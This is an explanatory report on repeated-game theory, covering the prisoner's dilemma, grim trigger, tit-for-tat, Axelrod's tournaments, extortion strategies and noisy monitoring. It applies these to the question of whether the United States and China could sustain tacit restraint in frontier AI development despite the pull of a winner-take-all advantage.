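# Repeated-game cooperation between rival powers and the winner-take-all problem for AI

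## What is a repeated game, and why might rivals cooperate without an enforcer?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round, so each can respond to what the other has done. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists use repeated games to explain how competing firms keep prices high without signing a cartel agreement. Political scientists use them to explain why hostile states sometimes hold back from arming or attacking, even though no court or world government could force them to. The United States and China now face the same problem with artificial intelligence, since they are competing to build the most capable systems and no common authority governs them.

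Game theorists call each round of a repeated game the stage game. Knowing what rivals would do if they played it only once helps show what repetition adds.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The stage game behind most of this theory dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US military, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet when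 both confess, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod put the payoffs in dollars. Each player either cooperates (stays silent, in Tucker's story) or defects (confesses). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
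| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates (5 here). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

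If the rival cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the rival defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both defect and finish with 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to choose defection, so it can happen even when neither is malicious or misjudges the other. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs unless someone can enforce it.

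Axelrod used trade as his example. Two industrial countries would both gain if both dropped their tariffs, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. The usual example from security is an arms race. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes how both sides build up, although both would gain from disarming, because neither wants to disarm while the other arms.

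### Repetition and the discount factor

If two players will meet again, a player who defects today may be worse off for it tomorrow. How much that prospect matters depends on the discount factor, usually written δ (delta), which is the weight from 0 to 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the present, while one with δ close to 1 values the next round almost as much as this one.

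The discount factor can represent patience. A government facing an election, for example, may care less about next year than one that expects to stay in office. The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be another round. The choice of interpretation makes little mathematical difference, as John Nash noted in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report. Multiplying the two values accounts for both, so a government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, and puts the chance that the rivalry continues in its present form at 0.8, has a discount factor of 0.72. The influence of expected later rounds on what players do now is known as the shadow of the future, after Axelrod's use of the word "shadow".

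The simplest way to turn that influence into a threat is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. The course slides of Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work out when it holds two players to cooperation, using the same payoffs as above. If both players follow it, each earns 3 in every round, and the discounted total is

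3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects instead gets 5 now and then 1 in every later round, because the rival has stopped cooperating for good:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

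The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is the difference between the payoff from exploiting the rival and the payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, a cooperator can expect a total of 30 and a defector 14. At δ = 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4, and cooperation fails. At δ = 0.5, both totals are 6. Since the future looks the same from every round, a player who has no reason to defect now has no reason to plan on defecting later.

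A threat only works if the player making it would carry it out. Grim trigger meets this condition because, once both players expect defection for ever, defecting is each one's best reply, so the punisher gives up nothing by punishing. The arrangement therefore needs no enforcer, but it does need a game without a known last round. Players who can see the end coming may reason backward from it and defect from the start (backward induction). Grim trigger is harsh, and there are gentler rules, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

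The required discount factor depends on the payoffs. When Jackson and colleagues double the temptation from 5 to 10 and leave the other payoffs unchanged, it rises from 1/2 to 7/9. (The players would then do better by taking turns to defect, for an average of 5 each, and many authors define the game to exclude this.) Lowering P, the payoff for mutual defection, lowers the required discount factor. If P were 0 and the temptation were still 5, 0.4 would be enough. S, the sucker's payoff, does not appear in the formula, because grim trigger players who trust each other to start by cooperating never expect to receive it. That is a reason to be a little suspicious of the formula as a guide to frightened rivals.

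### The folk theorem

Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of a more general result called the folk theorem. Several game theorists in the 1950s guessed that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough, and the theorem got its name because nobody could say whose idea it was. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Robert Aumann with the first precise and general proof, in 1959. His proof assumed that players care about their average payoff over an endless future. James Friedman showed in 1971 that a version of the result also holds when players value future payoffs less than present ones, provided they do not discount the future too heavily.

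According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces any given set of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach those averages by some pattern of moves, and each player must get at least as much as they could secure if everyone else were hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round, so with enough patience, an equilibrium can produce any reachable pair of averages in which both players get at least 1.

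The list of equilibria is long, and most of them are not mutual cooperation. Two players who defect in every round are in equilibrium, however patient they are. There is also an equilibrium for any fraction of rounds, from none to all, in which the players cooperate with each other. Even unequal arrangements can be equilibria. For example, both sides might cooperate for two rounds, and then in every third round one side defects while the other still cooperates. The first player averages about 3.7 per round and the second averages 2, which is still better than the 1 the second would get if the arrangement broke down.

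The theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate with no authority over them. It gives no reason to expect that they will, and it can't be used to predict which of the many equilibria two particular rivals will settle into. The theory does identify conditions that make cooperation harder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names large numbers of players, infrequent meetings, a high chance that the relationship will end for outside reasons, a short time horizon, and delay in observing what others did.

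### The stag hunt

In some rivalries, neither side gains by defecting while the other cooperates. An example is the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone. In Clifton's version, R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. These are the same numbers as in the prisoner's dilemma above, except that T falls from 5 to 2. This makes cooperation the best reply to cooperation, since a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

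Clifton separates two motives for defecting. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and fear is P − S, the loss avoided by defecting when the rival also defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both, with greed at 2 and fear at 1. In the stag hunt, greed is negative, so only fear remains. Fear alone can still prevent cooperation, because a player who expects the other to defect should defect too, so mutual defection is a second equilibrium.

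The economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize with Aumann, studied this problem during the Cold War. The Academy illustrates it with a game in which two countries choose between war and peace. Each gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. A country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3, and the neighbour gets 0. Neither wants war if the other is peaceful, but a government that thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or not expects 2.5 from war and only 2 from peace. Schelling thought that rational players who were sure of each other's payoffs would choose peace, though not all game theorists agree. He worried that a little nervousness could spread. If an armed householder and an armed burglar meet on the stairs, neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because the other might.

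A repeated prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when future rounds matter enough. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each player chooses, once and for all, between grim trigger and permanent defection. Two grim-trigger players get 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. If a defector meets a grim-trigger player, the defector gets 14 and the other gets 9. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, as in a stag hunt. The obstacle to cooperation is then a lack of confidence that the other side will cooperate, rather than the temptation to defect if it does.

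### Restraint between the United States and China

In AI, defecting would mean developing frontier systems (the most capable ones at a given time) as fast as possible and skipping safety work that slows development. Cooperating would mean developing them more slowly than is feasible and putting real effort into testing and controlling each system before building a stronger one. These definitions are simplified, since pace and safety effort both come in degrees, and a state could race while spending heavily on safety. They also treat each country as a single player, although private firms do most of the building.

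In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that such a programme might start the race its supporters believe they are responding to. Mateusz also quotes an argument that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. On that view, the payoff from winning alone (T) is below the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), so the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. The actual payoff from winning alone helps determine which game the rivals are in, but they will act on what they believe that payoff to be.

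Restraint of this sort could exist without a treaty. It is tacit when it rests only on what each side expects of the other and on how each would respond to a breach. Axelrod's best-known case comes from the trenches of the First World War, where front-line soldiers on both sides often avoided shooting to kill. According to one British account from 1915, nobody shelled the road that brought up the enemy's food because the enemy would have shelled the British rations in return. In one sector, both sides left the hour from 8 to 9 in the morning for "private business". The soldiers were violating their own commanders' orders and did not have to like or trust each other, but they expected to face the same unit for weeks. Axelrod thought that arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union could also evolve tacitly, once each knew that it would be dealing with the other indefinitely.

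Many people who write about AI doubt that this condition will last. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of a leader with "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This report uses the shorter term "decisive advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Advocates of racing have used similar language. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

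Rivals can sometimes reverse even a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the first nuclear weapons. A country that has them while its rival does not can use them and win, or wait and lose the advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. It did not, and two years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending an American monopoly that may have been decisive while it lasted. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that domination may require safety from both existing and future attacks, which is much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy.

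A bigger prize and a final advantage affect the grim-trigger condition differently. A bigger prize raises T, and with T = 100 the required discount factor is about 0.98. But it stays below 1 for any finite T, so sufficiently patient rivals could in principle still cooperate. A final advantage removes the threat of punishment. The defector's payoff of 1 in each later round was the rival's punishment, and a rival that has lost for good cannot punish anyone. A state that believed in such an advantage might then attempt a breakout, abandoning restraint to reach it before the other side could respond, and the other side, knowing this, might try to get there first.

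## How does tit-for-tat sustain cooperation, and what are its limits?

Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger. It starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move, so it answers each defection with only one of its own. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well, and existing experiments were little help because nearly all their subjects were new to the game. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The fourteen entries came from economics, psychology, political science, mathematics and sociology. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that chose its moves at random.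 The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before, so two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points per game, and two that always defected would each score 200.

Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won with an average score of 504. The top eight programs were the only "nice" ones, Axelrod's word for programs that were never the first to defect (he ignored defections in the last few moves). Their averages ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. The lowest-scoring nice program was grim trigger.

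Joss, another entry, shows how the others lost points. It played tit-for-tat but also defected at random after 10% of the rival's cooperative moves. When it did so on move 6 of a game against tit-for-tat, the two programs began retaliating against each other in turn. A second random defection on move 25 left both defecting until the end. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, so Joss outscored its rival but still did very badly.

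Axelrod published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and all the entrants knew how the first tournament had gone. He also hid the length of the games. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. Only Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

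Axelrod found that a more forgiving strategy, "tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th because some contestants had written programs to exploit lenient opponents. One of these programs, Tester, defected every other move unless its opponent retaliated. Tit for two tats never did, because Tester never defected twice in a row.

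Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. Its niceness avoids unnecessary conflict, and its retaliation discourages a rival from continuing to defect. Its forgiveness lets cooperation resume, and its clarity lets the rival work out that it will do well by cooperating.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the other player does. It won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, by cooperating with many programs. Axelrod noted that if each player wants only to finish ahead of the other, the game becomes zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and the best strategy is to always defect, however long the game lasts. This matters for rival powers, which often care about being ahead.

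### When tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself

The tournaments had a very long shadow of the future, so we can learn little from them about how patient players must be for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. Axelrod analyzed that question separately. Tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's previous move, so a sequence of moves that works against it once will work again. He showed that it is enough to check tit-for-tat against two strategies, one that defects in every round and one that alternates between defection and cooperation.

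| Reply to tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Total at δ = 0.9 | Total at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14 | 6.5 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 | 7.8 |

A player who always defects gets T once and P ever after, exactly as against grim trigger, so the condition for deterring that player is also the same: δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The alternating player gets

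T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). It is at least as good as alternating if R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when the discount factor is at least the larger of these two fractions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, while grim trigger requires only 1/2.

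The difference arises because tit-for-tat forgives. A player who defects once against grim trigger loses the rival's cooperation for ever, but against tit-for-tat the player can win it back by cooperating through one round of punishment. Defecting gains the player T − R now (2 points) and loses them R − S in the next round (3 points). A player who values the next round at less than two-thirds of this one therefore comes out ahead, and can repeat the cycle indefinitely. S matters here, although it played no part in the grim-trigger formula, because it is what the player receives for cooperating while the rival punishes them.

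Tit-for-tat can't sustain cooperation if the prize for defecting is large enough. With T at 100 and the other payoffs unchanged, the second fraction is 97/3, so the discount factor would have to be at least 32, but it can't exceed 1. One round of punishment can't outweigh a gain that large, however patient the players are. Grim trigger could still deter a patient enough rival because its punishment is permanent.

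Even when players are patient enough, tit-for-tat does not guarantee that cooperation will start, because permanent defection is also always a best reply to itself. Axelrod answered that reciprocators could arrive in a cluster. At δ = 0.9, they earn the same totals as for grim trigger, 30 from each other and 9 from a permanent defector. Their average exceeds the 10 that defectors earn from each other once about 5% of their meetings are with other reciprocators. This can't work for two powers that face only each other.

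### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main historical evidence is the tacit truces of the First World War. He relied on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had gathered diaries, letters and memoirs from almost every British division and estimated that soldiers practised "live and let live" in about a third of British tours in the trenches. Weakening the enemy opposite would help a battalion if a battle came, so in the short run shooting to kill was the better choice whatever the other side did. But both battalions preferred quiet to a steady exchange of casualties. They were therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, which they played repeatedly because the front hardly moved.

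Truces often began by accident, when both sides fetched their rations after dark or heavy rain made attacks impossible, and the quiet sometimes continued afterwards. When soldiers arranged truces openly, the high commands court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, but they found it harder to stop restraint that nobody had to negotiate.

The soldiers made sure the enemy did not mistake this restraint for weakness. German snipers, for example, fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. Retaliation was often heavier than tit-for-tat prescribes, and one British soldier wrote that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for every one they received. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the outgoing men explained the local understandings to the new arrivals. Some gunners satisfied headquarters by shelling the same place at the same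 time each day. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol.

Raids ended this system. The British high command began ordering parties of ten to two hundred men into the enemy's trenches to kill or capture the soldiers there. Battalions could not fake a raid, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. The generals mainly wanted to show their French allies that they were doing their part, and Axelrod thinks they did not fully realise that they were also ending the system. Battalions could no longer choose restraint. Those that had just been raided did not know whether another raid was coming, and headquarters now decided how hard to hit back, so exchanges no longer died down.

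The game theorist Ken Binmore, reviewing *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod's 1997 sequel, objects that these soldiers did not begin by being nice to each other. Tit-for-tat assumes a cooperative first move, so in his view it can't explain how enemies come to cooperate. The objection is fair about how the truces began, which Axelrod explains with rations and rain, details from the history and not from the model. The case is better evidence about how truces lasted and why they broke down. It also shows that restraint can suit one level of an organisation and not another. The Allied generals expected to win by attrition, so they saw an equal exchange of casualties as progress.

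### The choice of opponents

Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, but he thought tit-for-tat did well against an unusually wide range of them. He reweighted the second tournament in six ways to favour different types of program, and tit-for-tat won five times and came second once. He also simulated a thousand generations in which each program's share of the population grew with its score. Tit-for-tat led throughout, while programs that scored well by exploiting weak opponents declined as those opponents disappeared.

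Binmore is less impressed by tit-for-tat. When Linster repeated the simulation, tit-for-tat finished as the most common strategy but made up only a little over a sixth of the population. When he varied the starting mix of the same 63 programs, it finished most common only about a quarter of the time. When he included only the 26 simplest strategies, which need at most two internal states, grim trigger usually ended up with more than half the population. Much longer simulations by Probst, which allowed new strategies to appear, eventually favoured "mean" strategies that open by defecting to test whether the rival can be exploited.

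In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, so its original victory was likely but not certain. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping a run of mutual retaliation. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that some lesser-known entries did well in more varied fields. The tournaments are good evidence about those 63 programs, but much weaker evidence about two governments.

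### Credible punishment

Another problem arises even when both players use tit-for-tat. Suppose one of them defects once. In the next round, the injured player defects in response while the offender returns to cooperating. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting from then on. Starting with the retaliation, the injured player's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). If the injured player ignored the defection instead, cooperation would resume at once, worth R/(1 − δ).

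Retaliating leads to the same alternating payoffs as before, so it is worthwhile only if δ is at most (T − R)/(R − S), whereas tit-for-tat deters alternation only if δ is at least that fraction. Both conditions hold only when δ equals the fraction, which is 2/3 here. If players are more patient than this, tit-for-tat deters alternation, but a player does better by forgiving a defection than by punishing it. At δ = 0.9, forgiving is worth 30 and retaliating is worth 26.3. A rival who can work this out has reason to doubt the threat of retaliation. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem.

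Axelrod's framework offers a partial defence because it does not require players to calculate, so their strategies can be habits or standing procedures. In the trenches, men took revenge because they felt they owed it to dead comrades, and a threat of such revenge may be believable even when carrying it out would harm the side that made it. It is harder to rely on anger to make a threat believable when a government employs people to work out the consequences.

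### Drift and extortion

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it would drive out any small group that tried something else. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy without an element of chance is stable in this sense. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how tit-for-tat fails. In a population that uses it, players who always cooperate do just as well as everyone else, so their numbers can increase by chance. Once there are enough of them, permanent defectors can spread by exploiting them. Every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to some indirect invasion of this kind, so populations cycle between cooperation and defection.

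This result changes if players always have some chance of making a mistake. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a strategy that involves no randomness can then be stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat does not meet that requirement, as the sums above show.

Something similar could happen between two states, although they are not a population and nothing forces their strategies to drift. Axelrod noted that the ability to retaliate may take resources to maintain, so a player can benefit from giving it up when almost everyone else is nice. He suggested studying disarmament in this way. A long period of restraint could then weaken the states' ability to retaliate, which had made restraint safe.

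In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a more aggressive way to use conditional cooperation. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes their finding that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) gives the general definition. In an extortionate strategy, the player's average payoff above P is a fixed multiple, χ (chi), of the rival's:

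own payoff − P = χ × (rival's payoff − P), with χ greater than 1.

For χ = 3 and the usual payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after both defected. Against a rival who always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73 per round and the rival about 1.91. Anything the rival does to lower the extortioner's payoff also lowers its own. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) confirms that the rival's best reply is to always cooperate, which gives the extortioner more than R.

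Tit-for-tat is the limiting case in which χ is 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out. In a long game, it makes the two players' average payoffs equal, so nobody can extort a tit-for-tat player. But a tit-for-tat player and an extortioner both end up with P, the payoff for mutual defection. Two extortioners do no better against each other.

Extortion therefore works only on a rival who gives in, as people sometimes do. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which computer programs played extortionate strategies against human subjects. More than half of those programs finished with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given. Extortion beat a generous strategy when the game was long and the subjects knew they were facing a computer. In evolving populations,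 however, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that such strategies give way to less coercive ones. García and van Veelen note that extortion can help cooperation get started but never lasts as a stable outcome. These two results depend on strategies replacing one another across a population, so they offer little reassurance to the weaker side when there are only two rivals.

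Two of Axelrod's theorems hold regardless of which strategies enter the tournament. First, a strategy that may be the first to cooperate can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor is high enough; otherwise, a rival that always defects will profit from it. Second, a nice strategy can be an equilibrium only if it might respond to the rival's first defection, because if it were sure to ignore a defection in some round, the rival could defect in that round and lose nothing. Binmore rejects niceness, forgiveness and clarity as general rules, but he agrees that a successful strategy between two players has to retaliate.

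## What happens when rivals cannot see clearly what the other did?

The strategies described so far assume that each player knows exactly what the other did in the last round. Governments rarely know this about a rival. They rely on intelligence reports, satellite pictures and guesswork, so they can mistake restraint for a breach or the reverse. Game theorists call this noisy monitoring. Players can also make errors of execution, as when a patrol strays over a border that its commanders meant to respect. Both kinds of error cause problems for tit-for-tat, but they don't always have the same solution.

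### How one error spreads

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat and cooperate until round 2, when A misreads B's cooperation as a defection.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but A sees a defection | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

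In round 3, A punishes a defection that never happened. B sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 4. By then A has seen B cooperate and has gone back to cooperating, so B's retaliation looks like a new attack. Each believes the other started it, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round.

Only another error can end the alternation, and that error is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If the player who is about to retaliate misreads the last defection as cooperation, both players cooperate again. If the player who is about to cooperate misreads the last move as a defection, both defect until a third error. *Include noise*, a page in the manual for a tournament program named after Axelrod, gives a sample run in which an error in round 4 starts the alternation and another in round 8 leaves both players defecting.

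It is possible to work out how much time the players spend in each condition. Let e be the small chance that a player misreads the other's move in any round. Either player's error can end mutual cooperation, so it gives way to alternation with a chance of about 2e per round. Alternation gives way to mutual cooperation with chance e and to mutual defection with chance e. Mutual defection gives way to alternation with chance 2e. In the long run these movements must balance, which requires the players to spend twice as long alternating as cooperating, and as long defecting as cooperating. Half of the alternating rounds have A defecting alone and half have B defecting alone, so each of the four possible outcomes takes up a quarter of the time. The average payoff is

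(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other's moves do only as well as two players who toss coins. This is true however rare the errors are, so reducing them delays the decline in cooperation but doesn't prevent it. If each player misreads 1% of moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Grim trigger players do even worse, because their first error ends cooperation for good.

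### Repairs to tit-for-tat

The simplest repair is to let some defections pass. A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and also answers a defection with cooperation some fraction q of the time. If q is too high, the rival will take advantage of it. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, one defection gains the rival T − R (2 points) and then costs R − S (3 points). A generous player retaliates only with probability 1 − q, so a very patient rival has no reason to defect if

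(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R.

With these payoffs, 3(1 − q) must be at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A rival that defects in every round averages 1 + 4q, which beats the 3 points from cooperation only if q is above 1/2, so the limit stays at 1/3. At q = 1/3, a single misreading leads to two retaliations on average before one of the players lets a defection pass. When rivals are less patient, the limit drops to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

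Contrite tit-for-tat deals with a player's own mistakes. If A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round, and A accepts the punishment without retaliating. Both are cooperating again two rounds after the accident. This works only if A knows it made the mistake. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A retaliates and thinks this is justified, but B thinks it is an attack. Neither is contrite, so they alternate defections as before.

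A player using win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. If both players use this strategy and one defects by accident, the offender gets 5 and defects again, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperating. The same process corrects a misreading, but takes one round longer. However, a rival who always defects against a Pavlov player alternates between 5 and 1, because the Pavlov player tries cooperating again every other round. With these payoffs, the rival averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, a rival who discounts the future at all does better by always defecting.

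*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares strategies that use only the previous round's moves. One of these, win-stay lose-shift, repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It can be evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, errors are rare, and the benefits of cooperation are large enough relative to the sacrifice it requires. When players take turns, as governments reacting to each other's programmes often do, every stable cooperative strategy involves some randomness, and none is evolutionarily stable.

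Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all three repairs in tournaments with random errors. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Pavlov did well only in some conditions. The errors in this study were errors of execution, which contrition can fix. Two governments that misread each other's secret programmes would have to rely more on generosity, and accept that a rival will sometimes get away with a real breach.

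### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Players sometimes need to punish even when they know that nobody has defected. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this with a model of a cartel. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others have produced. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold more than its share, or only that demand was weak. The firms hold back production until the price falls below a trigger level. They then punish by competing normally for a fixed period before holding back again.

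In equilibrium, no firm cheats. All the firms know this, so when the price falls, they know that weak demand caused it. They start a price war anyway, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would gain by secretly producing more. In one example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends about a fifth of its time in price wars. Green and Porter note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars hold the cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

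The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both players hear an alarm in 10% of rounds when both cooperate, and in 50% of rounds when one defects. After each alarm, both defect for a fixed number of rounds. A player who cheats gains 2 points now and raises the chance that punishment starts in the next round by 40 percentage points, so the punishment must take away at least 2/(0.9 × 0.4), or about 5.6 points. Four rounds of mutual defection take away 5.3 points and five take away 6.0, so the players need five. False alarms then keep them in punishment for a third of the time, and the total value of the arrangement falls from 30 to 24.6, which is still much better than the 10 they would get from permanent defection.

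If the alarm sounds in only 30% of rounds when one player defects, the punishment would have to take away 11.1 points to deter defection. Even permanent defection takes away only 10.5, because false alarms have already reduced what the players stand to lose. Patience and the will to retaliate don't help. The players need better information, or a form of restraint that is less tempting to break. Porter found that a cartel does best by giving up some of its monopoly profit in normal times, so that price wars can be shorter or rarer. Rival states might likewise do better with modest limits than with strict ones.

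### Timing and the type of information

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), by Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce, shows that quicker information doesn't always help cooperation. Shorter rounds make cooperation easier when partners see each other's actions perfectly, because punishment comes sooner. But if partners see only noisy signals, a shorter round also gives them less evidence about what happened.

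When partners see only imperfect signals of each other's actions, the effect on cooperation depends on whether those signals are bad news or good news. Bad news is an event, such as an accident, that happens more often when someone shirks. Accidents are rare while everyone cooperates, so partners can punish them promptly and seldom do so by mistake. Good news is an event, such as a success, that happens more often when everyone works hard. Most short periods contain no success even when nobody shirks, so partners who reviewed the results every day would have to punish almost constantly, and cooperation would collapse. They can do better by receiving a whole year's results at once and punishing only when the entire record is poor, because they then punish by mistake less often and the same threat deters shirking throughout the year.

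In AI, a leak about a secret training run would be bad news in this sense, and published safety tests would be good news. A government that followed the model would respond quickly to leaks and judge a rival's safety work over a much longer period.

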